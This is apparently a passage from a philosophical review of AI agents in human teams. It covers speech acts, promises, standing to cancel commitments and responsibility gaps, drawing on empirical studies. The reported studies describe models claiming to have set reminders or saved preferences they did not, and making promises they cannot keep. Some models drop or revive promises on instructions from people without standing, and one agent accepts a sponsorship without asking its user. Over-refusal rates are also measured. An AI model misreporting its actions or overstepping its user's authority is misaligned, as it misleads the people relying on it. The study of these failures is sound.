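Under the principle, supporters of a policy encouraging warehouses to bring in talking humanoid robots could not argue that friendly robots make up for workers seeing less of one another. They could still defend the robots on other grounds, such as efficiency, because the principle does not determine how to weigh relationships against everything else.

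Bieber and Unruh raise two risks besides replacement. If managers use AI colleagues to monitor staff, people may stop chatting or grumbling together. And if an AI colleague is always patient, human colleagues may start to seem a nuisance. But strict priority for human contact, taken literally, lets a very small loss of it outweigh any amount of companionship from AI, even for workers who would gladly accept the exchange.

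### A misleading model for designers

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have long used the language of teams to set standards for automation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes a "Basic Compact" among people who work together, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, put them ahead of short-term ones where necessary, and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out must let the others know. Everyone involved must also be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

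Aircraft automation has broken this compact in dangerous ways. When ice builds up on a wing, an automatic system can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the system nears its limits, and then have to take over late and unprepared. They would expect a human co-pilot who was struggling to hold the aircraft level to tell them.

Klein and colleagues also point out that the more a machine adapts to its users, the harder it may be for them to predict. They judged that no automation existing or on the horizon in 2004 could enter fully into a Basic Compact. But they could imagine agents eventually joining a team as a young child or a novice does, with limited abilities and a tendency to take things literally.

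Language models have since made the complaint about literal-mindedness much weaker. The duty to signal is still a problem, as the Davos case shows. Heyneman's agent could have asked him in perfect English before it agreed to the sponsorship, but it didn't.

Designers can improve how an automated agent behaves without deciding whether it is a teammate. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that users must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. These demands are sensible, but one could also make them of a crane, so meeting them does not make an agent a team member. They also apply only to the agent, whereas in an operating theatre the anaesthetist can tell the surgeon to stop.

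Some critics want to give up the metaphor of AI as a teammate. They argue that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may distrust them and reject them from the team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the metaphor also harms design. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, quotes his call to speak of "powerful tool-like appliances" instead of autonomous teammates. According to the review, the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human sociability and blurs responsibility, while the idea of a "supertool" directs them towards predictable results and human control.

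More recent work by Hughes and Habli partly supports the critics. They observe that definitions of human-AI teams involve considering a computer as if it were human. With enough generosity, they write, one could find team qualities such as interdependence in a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator.

The experiments do not settle how AI teammates affect real workplaces. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), earlier studies overwhelmingly used chatbots built for one user, video game bots, or people pretending to be AI systems. This limits the evidence for and against the teammate metaphor equally.

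Shneiderman's alternative is hard to apply to Heyneman's case, because people normally control a tool while they use it, and Heyneman was asleep. Wood proposes a model between tool and teammate, mainly for medicine and war, in which people are "handlers" of AI systems, as they are of working dogs. A handler needs training with the particular animal and a sense of what it can and cannot do, and remains responsible for the outcome. Wood regards the comparison as a starting point, and expects people eventually to see these systems as collaborators. Until then, people can rely on an AI system for things they cannot do themselves without regarding it as a colleague, just as a customs officer relies on a dog to find drugs she cannot smell.

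## Taking part in team talk without holding a position in the team

Unlike a customs dog, which can only signal that a suitcase contains drugs, an AI agent built on a language model can explain itself in writing, argue with the people it works with and offer to do further checks. Anyone who denies that such an agent is a member of the team has to explain how it can contribute so much to the team's discussions without belonging to it.

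People also sometimes take part in a team's discussion without holding a position in the team. When doctors and nurses discuss a patient at his bedside, his daughter may report that he once reacted badly to penicillin, warn them that he hides his tablets, and object to sending him home on Friday. The staff should listen to her, and what she tells them may change the treatment. But she is not a member of the clinical team and cannot prescribe a drug or approve the discharge.

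On the third view of membership, an AI system is in a similar position to the daughter, with communicative participation but no social status. The comparison is limited, because the daughter has rights and duties, and the staff could blame her if she lied about the penicillin. Nobody could hold an AI system responsible for its statements in this way, so someone else may have to take responsibility for them. Who that is depends on what the statements are for.

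### What people do with words

A *speech act* is an action that someone performs by speaking or writing. "The window is open" can be a report, a complaint or a request to close it. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) applies a standard classification of speech acts to chatbots. Assertives describe how things are, and directives try to get the listener to do something. Expressives convey a state of mind, such as gratitude. Commissives commit the speaker to a future action. Performatives change something because the speaker utters them, as when a head of state declares war.

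Each kind of speech act can fail in a different way. An assertive may be false. A performative has no effect if the speaker lacks the authority for it, as when a private citizen declares war on France. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that chatbots should avoid performatives in most contexts because they lack this authority too. They are also wary of expressives, since a chatbot may have no state of mind to express. They expected promises to fail if the system could not remember them or had no means of keeping them. Many agents now have memory and tools, so this last worry applies only to some systems.

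The table covers seven speech acts that are common in working teams.

| Speech act | What it requires of the speaker | Can an AI system meet this? | Who must stand behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Grounds for the claim, and readiness to defend or withdraw it | Largely, although philosophers dispute whether it asserts anything | Whoever put the system to this use, and anyone who passes the report on as fact |
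| Warning | Grounds for thinking that a danger is real and matters to the listener | Largely, if it has the right data | The organisation that relies on it to raise the alarm |
| Recommendation | A grasp of the listener's goals and of what would serve them | Often, but less so if nobody has stated the goals | The person who adopts it |
| Objection | A reason against a proposal, and a right to a hearing if it is to hold up the work | It can give the reason, but has no right to a hearing of its own | A person who takes it up, or whoever made the rule that work must pause |
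| Promise | The ability to do the thing, and an obligation to the person who receives the promise | The ability, if it has the tools; the obligation is doubtful | The person or organisation that will owe the action |
| Order | Authority over the listener | No, but it can pass on someone else's order | The manager who has the authority |
| Approval | The right to commit the team | No, but it can apply a rule or record a decision | The person entitled to make the final decision |

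Reports, warnings, recommendations and objections depend mostly on their content. If an AI system warns of a drug interaction, a pharmacist can check the warning against the patient's record, and it is as true or false as it would be coming from a doctor. Orders and approvals, however, depend on who gives them. Software already "approves" small expense claims in many companies, but under a rule that the finance department made and has to answer for.

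Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that someone who refuses a request normally has to give a reason, while a legitimate order creates an obligation without further justification. An AI system may phrase a message as an order, such as "Check the dose again." A nurse who ignores it may well have to explain herself, but to the ward manager or the patient rather than to the system.

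### Whether a language model asserts anything

Even a plain report from an AI system may not be an assertion, because producing a true sentence is not enough to assert something. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not have told anyone anything. Williams and Bayne (2024) use this example in *Chatting with Bots*, which presents arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions.

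They give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, people use chatbots because they are often informative, and developers train them to be. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories. People complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when they assume it presented something as a fact, not when it invents a dragon for a bedtime story. Third, chatbots can defend what they have written with reasons, and withdraw it if someone shows that it is wrong.

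According to the objections, a speaker must understand her sentence and be capable of believing it and intending to say it. On many accounts, she must also be able to keep track of what her listener thinks. The 2026 paper *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* argues that language models fail this last requirement because they cannot learn causal relations and therefore cannot understand other minds. The argument depends on its claim about causal relations, which is partly a claim about what models can do and may not hold for all of them.

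Another objection, which Butlin and Viebahn (2025) defend in *AI assertion*, is that assertion is a practice with rules, and speakers must be open to sanctions if they break them. People can lose confidence in a chatbot, and its developers can use their complaints to retrain it. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility is not bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. In their example, users do not punish a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough of them have pressed a complaint button.

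Williams and Bayne also cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who denies that chatbots have interests of their own or the intentions that assertion requires. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes Gubelmann's view that words get their meaning from a community's practices, which leave traces in the training data that a model can learn. If Gubelmann is right on both points, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" can have its ordinary meaning when a chatbot produces it, although nobody has asserted it. The staff can still read, check and act on the sentence.

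Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more sympathetic to machine speech. In their main example, a bank's credit-scoring system gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank rejects her mortgage application. We naturally describe the system as saying that Lucie is a poor risk. Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion depend too much on incidental features of human communication, and they predict that a more abstract theory would fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not supplied this theory or shown that it would improve on existing ones.

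The machine may also speak as a proxy for someone else. Philip Nickel, who proposed this in 2013, imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel later applied the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses the fines in advance, so the department speaks through the system.

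Williams and Bayne raise two problems. The first is that when somebody chats with a general-purpose chatbot at home, it is unclear whose proxy the chatbot would be. The second depends on which of two sorts of proxy a chatbot is. A person who reads out a prepared statement only passes it on, and a chatbot seems to do more than this. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes claims about what his employer thinks, and people can hold him to those claims. If a chatbot is like the spokesman, all the original objections apply again.

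The first problem is less serious at work. A hospital that installs an AI system in its operating theatres has chosen the system and told the staff when to rely on it. Even so, it would be odd to say that the hospital asserted that a particular patient was bleeding before any human had considered the matter. It is more plausible that the hospital is accountable for giving its staff a system whose reports they are supposed to act on, which an organisation can be without being the author of those reports.

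Williams and Bayne themselves prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is on the way to making assertions but may not yet meet all the conditions. Chatbots likewise have some of the relevant abilities, and others only in part. Green and Michel doubt that being a speech act is a matter of degree. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks users are engaged in a kind of make-believe, but Williams and Bayne object that this puts a chatbot on the same level as a calculator.

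A team can leave much of this dispute open, but it needs to know who will answer for a report that turns out to be wrong. A distinction from *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) is more useful for this. A system that labels pictures of tigers correctly conforms to a norm. A speaker participates in the norm if she can also appeal to it when challenged, for instance by pointing out that leopards have spots. Schlangen thought that the systems of 2022 could only conform. Current agents give reasons and correct misunderstandings, so they now do much of what he meant by participation. But they still cannot suffer the consequences of being wrong, which is why Schlangen holds that the organisations that deploy them must take on their "commitments".

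*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) places responsibility for an output entirely with the people who design, operate and use the system. On this view, someone who interprets the output and relies on it as true takes on whatever responsibility goes with the claim.

### Promises that nothing can keep

A team can check a report before acting on it, but a promise is harder to check because people rely on it for something that has not happened yet. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises to do something after the current reply when nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. Unlike a broken promise, which comes to light later, an *empty commitment* is already empty when the agent makes it. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes an empty commitment if it promises to remind her of something tomorrow.

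A promise can be empty in three ways:

- The agent lacks the ability, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The agent will not be running at the right time, as when it promises a reminder but has no scheduler.
- The promise depends on another person whom the agent cannot instruct, as in "A colleague will call you back".

Tang and colleagues also counted two related failures. An agent may claim to have done something it has not done, such as setting a reminder, or it may promise to act and have the right tool but never use it.

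They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a call, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. They gave the requests to four fairly small open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models.

Each model ran in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. In half of the runs, the instructions also stated what the agent could do after its reply ended.

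With no tools and no such statement, the open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they had not. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for the best model to 59.7% for the worst. A scheduler reduced the rate to 14.8%. A memory reduced it only to 28.8%, partly because models often claimed to have saved a preference without saving it.

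Tang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as an example of a frontier model. Without tools, it failed in only 4.4% of responses. It usually told the user it could not do what she wanted, or explained how she could arrange it herself. It never claimed, in any set-up, to have done something it had not.

Tang and colleagues then tried three ways of making the open-weight models more honest. They told the model what it could do after its reply, gave it a "capability card" with instructions never to promise anything it had not arranged, or used an automatic checker that examined each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. Because a model could avoid empty promises by refusing everything, they also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the model declined. The table gives approximate failure rates, and the increase in over-refusal in the set-up with a scheduler.

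| Fix | Failure rate, no tools | Failure rate, with a scheduler | Rise in over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | – |
| State the facts | 25% | 15% | 1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5% | 10% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 0.8 points |

Checking and rewriting worked best, although over-refusal rose by five points in the set-up with a memory. This method makes the reply honest but does not set the reminder, a limitation the failure rates do not reflect. A user who asked for a reminder at nine o'clock now knows she will not get it, which is better than wrongly expecting it.

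The 45.9% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary users. The checker sometimes mistook an honest refusal or a question for an empty promise, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as low as 31.5%. They also wrote about half of the requests themselves, because people in older chat logs seldom asked chatbots to do anything later. The chatbots failed much less often on requests adapted from voice assistants and customer service. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is also imperfect, because that model judged all the replies, including its own. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference. A company that uses a small, cheap model for customer chat has more reason to worry than one that uses a leading model.

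### Who may cancel a promise

An agent that can keep its promises also faces the problem of standing in a team, where several people give it instructions. *Standing* is a particular person's entitlement to demand, cancel or release a particular commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with Tang's, examine the power to release in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*

In their example, Alice asks the team's AI agent to book a meeting room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final. The agent replies, "Will do. Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." Wei and colleagues write the resulting commitment as

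c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩.

Here A is the agent and y is the creditor, the person to whom it owes the action, in this case Alice. The condition φ is that the agenda is final, and the action α is the booking. The set of people with standing over the commitment is

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c},

where π is the policy of the organisation that runs the agent. Alice therefore has standing, and so does anyone whom she has named to decide or whom the policy authorises. Nobody has standing merely because of seniority. If Alice has named nobody and the policy authorises nobody else, St(c) contains only Alice.

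Now Bob, a colleague at Alice's level, tells the agent not to book Maple. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a written policy to follow, handled this well. It sent Alice a private message, and she replied that she still needed the room. It passed this on to Bob and went on answering other people's questions. When the agenda became final, it checked that Maple was free, booked it and let Alice know.

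Other messages would have called for other responses:

- If Alice tells the agent not to book the room, or hints that she no longer needs it, the promise ends.
- If Alice has named Bob to decide and he cancels, the promise also ends, but the agent should tell Alice.
- If Alice's manager cancels, the promise stands unless the policy gives managers this power. Where there was no policy, Wei and colleagues did not score a manager's own cancellation, because it has no single right answer.
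- If Bob reports that Alice has changed her mind, the agent should ask her.
- If Bob writes that Maple is closed on Friday, he needs no standing, because anyone can supply a fact. The agent should check whether it is true.
- If Alice cancels and Bob then tells the agent to go ahead after all, the promise remains cancelled.

Wei and colleagues built 1,440 scripted episodes of this kind by combining fifteen situations, two policy conditions, a short or long delay, and eight tasks in three wordings each. Their results for six models come from the 1,080 episodes about six of the tasks. They had used the other two tasks, including the room booking, to tune the experiment.

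Without a policy, some of the more capable models dropped a promise almost regardless of who told them to. When a colleague without standing directly told them to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the creditor's manager cancelled, they dropped it in 97% and 100%. The two models also failed to carry out 31% and 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one task left out the text that the agent was supposed to post. Forgetting and faulty instructions therefore explain some of the dropped promises, but far from all of them.

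Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor herself had cancelled it. In one room-booking run, it acknowledged that it should not book Maple and then booked it a few messages later. When a colleague revived a promise that the creditor had cancelled, five of the six models did what the colleague asked in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

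A one-paragraph policy helped the more capable models a great deal. Under it, only the person who made a request, or someone that person named, could cancel it, and managers had no such authority by default. The agent had to check any other cancellation with the requester. With this policy, GPT-6.1 Sol handled a colleague's direct cancellation correctly in 83% of runs, up from 17%, and its accuracy across all situations rose from 50% to 81%.

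The policy did little for models that lost track of cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of the promises that someone with standing had cancelled, down from 67% without the policy. For these models, Wei and colleagues added a ledger in which the agent recorded each promise, its recipient, and whether it was still open. With the ledger but not the policy, the figure for Qwen3.5-9B fell to 6%.

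But a ledger without a policy created a new problem, because the models recorded cancellations from people without standing as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, and then acted on those mistaken records. With both measures, GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, reached 83% accuracy, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models that Wei and colleagues tested this way also improved, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

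The ledger's design matters too. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a list that showed only whom each promise was for, three of them carried out more cancelled promises than before, because the list still showed those promises as open.

In these episodes, only the creditor answered the agent's questions. In a real team, the agent could ask Bob why he wanted to cancel, and might learn that he had booked a bigger room for the same meeting. The experiments still show that a model can follow instructions well but be poor at judging whose instructions count.

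### Whose promise it is

Both studies model the agent as the one that owes the action, which is convenient but does not show that an AI agent can owe anybody anything. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not own their outputs as commitments and cannot bear moral responsibility for them.

Suppose the agent forgets to book Maple, and Alice has to receive her clients in a corridor. If she complains to the agent, it will probably apologise. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz see reasons to doubt that chatbots are capable of apology, which normally expresses remorse and takes responsibility. Either way, Alice needs someone to find her another room and make sure this doesn't happen again.

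If Alice's company has agreed to back the agent's promises, she knows to go to the company. In the notation above, the company replaces A and everything else stays the same. Alice is still the creditor, so she, not Bob, can release the promise. The rules about standing therefore work whether or not an AI agent can owe anything.

If no person or organisation backs an agent's promise, the promise is closer to a forecast. Alice may reasonably rely on an agent that has booked the right room a hundred times, as she might rely on a good weather forecast, but if the agent fails on Friday, nobody has broken a promise to her.

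An agent cannot create this backing by itself. When Heyneman's agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, the businessman on the other side still needed Heyneman's own commitment. An organisation can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance which promises its agents may make and telling the people who deal with them.

The backer also has to know what the agent has promised. If the company replaces its agent in March, somebody must be able to find the promises the old one made in February. The ledger in Wei and colleagues' experiment was for the agent's own use, but a record that staff could read would also serve this purpose.

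It is fair to expect an organisation to take responsibility for an agent's empty promises in particular, because the organisation can find out what the agent is able to do before anyone uses it. For example, an agent that promises to send a reminder tomorrow cannot do so unless the organisation has set it up with a scheduler.

Löhr doubts that a company's backing can solve the problem in general. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that learns from its owner over many months. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six, it agrees, and she comes home to cold food. Löhr thinks complaining to Amazon would be pointless, because the device is not defective and still has to learn. The engineers could not have predicted or controlled what it did. But promises are owed to particular people, and nobody seems to owe this owner anything. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

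People normally need some control over an event, or some chance of foreseeing it, before anyone can blame them for it, but they need neither to take on an obligation. An insurer doesn't cause a storm or know when it will come, but it still has to pay for the damaged roof. Similarly, a company can commit to making good its agent's promises without foreseeing each one. This closes Löhr's gap only where a company has made such a commitment, and the maker of the oven owner's device may well not have done so.

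### Whether taking part can turn into a position

Groups often give people positions without deciding to. A retired engineer who keeps coming to a village's meetings about flooding may find after a year that nobody wants to vote until she has spoken. If speaking regularly can give her a position, it might also give one to an AI system that has reported, warned and objected at every project meeting for two years. People would wait for its view, remind one another of what it wrote last month, and feel that something had gone wrong if nobody had consulted it. On this argument, it would be artificial to insist that the system held no position in the group.

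In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens offers some support for the argument. He asks whether an emailed promise, order or job offer still counts as one when a language model may have written it. If the answer depended on the writer's intentions, people could no longer be confident about ordinary work email. Cousens suggests that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", roughly a shared record of what the parties have said and what follows from it. An AI system's contributions also add to this record.

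Löhr goes further. The only words people have for what chatbots do are words such as "state" and "promise", which imply commitments. He would rather extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that their output is not speech.

These are good reasons to think that an AI system's words have effects. Once it has warned a surgeon about a drug, she may have to explain why she went ahead. What it says can also affect how the people in a group behave towards one another. But the surgeon owes her explanation to the patient and the hospital, not to the AI system. If the villagers vote without hearing the engineer, she can complain that they ignored her, and if her advice leads to a flooded street, they can demand an explanation from her. So far, the AI system has not been in either position, however many meetings it has contributed to.

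Cousens's proposal is compatible with this. If an AI-written email really is a job offer, the company has to employ the applicant. The email can fully count as an offer without giving the system that wrote it any position in the company.

A company could, however, give its AI system a position, for example by announcing that nobody may launch a product before the system has commented. The system would then have one of the outward signs of social status, although only its human colleagues would complain if somebody broke the rule.

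An AI system can gain real authority without anyone deciding to grant it. If managers gradually stop approving anything the system has objected to, its objections work as vetoes. The system still holds no position in the team, but a newcomer watching the meetings could easily think it did.

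## Who answers for what a team of humans and AI does

When managers treat an AI system's objections as vetoes, they may also start to treat its silence as approval. Suppose a company launches a heater after the system raises no objection, and the heater burns a customer. The managers say they relied on the system, and the system's supplier says they should have checked. The customer wants to know who is responsible, but someone can be responsible in one sense of the word and not in another.

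### Four kinds of responsibility

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The case helps distinguish four kinds of responsibility.

- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. The driver has it, as would a loose roof tile that fell on someone.
- Moral responsibility makes it fair to blame people or to demand that they justify themselves. Few would blame this driver, though some would say that he owes the child's parents an explanation.
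- Professional responsibility comes with a job. The driver has to check his brakes before he sets off, and his employer can discipline him if he doesn't, even if nobody gets hurt.
- Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns. Under strict liability, a court can order someone to pay compensation without finding any fault, and it can make such orders against companies as well as people.

An AI system can cause harm, but it has no professional licence to lose and no money of its own to pay damages. A parliament could make AI systems liable, as parliaments have done with companies, but someone would still have to provide the money.

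Moral responsibility has two classic conditions, control and knowledge, which Matthias (2004) takes as his starting point in *The responsibility gap*. A person meets the control condition if she could choose freely between different actions, and the knowledge condition if she knew the relevant facts or, as many philosophers would add, should have known them. A nurse lacks knowledge if she gives the wrong drug because the manufacturer mixed up the labels, and lacks control if she drops a vial because someone knocks her arm.

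### The argument for a responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, the two conditions usually show whom to hold responsible. According to Matthias, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

Matthias argued that machines that learn while they operate upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the movements of the people who work there. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

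Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine in turn, and ruled out all three. The argument for a responsibility gap runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
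2. Some AI systems cause harms that their makers could not predict and their users could not control.
3. So neither the makers nor the users are morally responsible for these harms.
4. The AI systems are not morally responsible either.
5. There is nobody else who could be.
6. So nobody is morally responsible for these harms.

Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible, because holding someone responsible implies that punishment would make sense, and punishment has to make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is hard to believe that the robot would suffer. If it did, Sparrow adds, people would have to mourn it as they mourn a soldier, and the army would lose its main reason for using robots.

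The weakest part of the argument is the move from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of responsibility. If a dog has already bitten three people and its owner lets it run loose in a park, he cannot say whom it will bite next, but he is responsible for the fourth bite. Sparrow considers whether an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon similarly accepts the risk of error, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the risk is not just inaccuracy. This distinguishes the weapon from artillery, but it is less clear why it should excuse the officer, who knew about the difference when he gave the order.

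Matthias also argues that known risks do not help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without such a guarantee. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts cannot predict each mistake, but it can expect some and limit the damage. The gap argument is more convincing when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

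Matthias thinks that having a person approve everything an AI system does would often defeat the purpose of using it. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Sparrow accepts that human approval would, for some time, avoid the problem of who is responsible, but expects the speed of combat to make it impractical. He also points out that approval may not be enough. A fighter pilot who fires at a plane because an AI system has labelled it hostile makes the final decision, but he relies on the system's judgement.

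The numbered argument concerns cases where nobody deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls this a gap in culpability and distinguishes it from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The accountability gaps concern people's ability to get an explanation, including from public bodies. Active responsibility concerns whether the people who build and use a system see preventing harm as their job. A hospital could therefore explain an AI system's error to a patient, and take steps to prevent another, even if nobody deserved blame.

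### Whether the people in charge fill the gap

Nyholm, one of the two philosophers who set out the criteria for a good colleague, replies that robots do not act alone. They pursue goals that people have given them, and people can usually stop them or change their software. He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult, who supervises, is responsible.

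Sparrow uses child soldiers to argue for the opposite conclusion. Commanders cannot fully control them, he argues, and they are too young to be responsible, so no one is responsible when they kill civilians. Nyholm's example is more persuasive here. Most people would hold the commander responsible for what the children did, partly because he chose soldiers who could not be responsible themselves. Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of recruiting children but not of each killing. That difference would matter more at a war crimes trial than to a family who wanted an explanation and compensation.

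Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people by asking who supervises the system, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. With a self-driving car, the answers may point to both the owner, who chooses the destination, and the manufacturer, which monitors and updates the software.

Some critics object that current robots cannot collaborate at all, so the people who supervise them are simply using a tool. But if an automated car injures someone, the same people are responsible whether the car is a teammate or a tool. A company can therefore decide who will answer for its AI system's mistakes without first deciding which of the two the system is.

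In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that AI has created a gap in responsibility. He therefore disagrees both with those who would stop using AI because of the gap and with those who look for ways to bridge it. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of things. People already correct a misbehaving system, restrict what it can do or stop using it, much as they might with a careless colleague. But these measures, like blaming the system, don't compensate anyone.

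The word "autonomous" may make the gap look wider than it is. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that engineers use it for a system that can operate without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt its own moral principles. A system that is autonomous in the engineers' sense has not taken over anyone's moral responsibility. Medsker and Virmani warn that if a company attributes a failure to "autonomous behavior", people may stop asking who trained the system and gave it its permissions.

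They go further and argue that when a system appears to decide, it is always applying goals and limits that people chose. This is too strong if it means that somebody chose the outcome, because people can choose every permission and still be surprised by what an agent does with them. The claim is better as advice to look at the permissions, since people usually had far more control over those than over the act.

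### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI typically involves too many responsible people, rather than too few, as is usually feared. He is concerned with answerability in the narrower sense of owing others a justification. He thinks a person can be answerable for a harm even if she did nothing wrong, as long as she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

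Williams's lorry driver meets this test, since all drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting pedestrians. He may only need to tell the parents that he took every care and that the accident was beyond his control, but he must not tell them that their child's death has nothing to do with him. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason for doing something does not disappear when a person fails to act on it. For example, a father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, but couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver can no longer avoid the accident, but he can do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

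In Kiener's example of shared causation, Carol has designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. One foggy day, the sensors detect a brief clearing, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and neither can use the other's part as an excuse. The people who tested the car, designed its warnings or approved it for the road may be answerable too.

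By this test, an AI agent that cannot have obligations is not answerable for a harm, however large its part in it. Even if the agent did most of the work, the people around it are no less answerable.

But Kiener argues that nobody has the time to question everyone who contributed to the harm, and that picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that someone suitable take responsibility by declaring that she will answer for it. The others can then question her without treating her unfairly, because she has given them permission.

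One objection is that a bereaved family may want more than an explanation. Kiener allows for blame if an inquiry finds that someone was at fault, and challenges his critics to say why people would need it otherwise. They could reply that an explanation doesn't cover funeral costs or make the next manufacturer more careful. Amends and sanctions therefore need a basis, such as a contract, an insurance policy or a law. Lawmakers have not met this need everywhere. Medsker and Virmani note that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

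Assigning responsibility among many contributors is also an old problem, familiar from large bureaucracies and industrial disasters. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to this "problem of many hands" and to questions about how groups act. If so, organisations already have some experience of dealing with it, though not always successfully.

### The person who takes the blame

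When many contributors are involved in an accident, organisations often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

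One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them when the speed readings had become unreliable.

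Office workers can end up in a similar position without any accident. Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems that support decisions. Their 2026 study, which SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes, found three arrangements:

- The AI system is an assistant. A clinician, for instance, considers its advice but makes the decision and answers for it.
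- The AI system is an arbiter. It approves or refuses a loan, for example, and an employee has to explain the result to the customer.
- The AI system is a manager. It produces a schedule that staff follow by default, and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.

The mismatch between authority and accountability was greatest when the system was an arbiter. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what a customer might do differently. They also wanted to be able to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Without these, a loan officer has to defend a refusal she can't properly explain or change.

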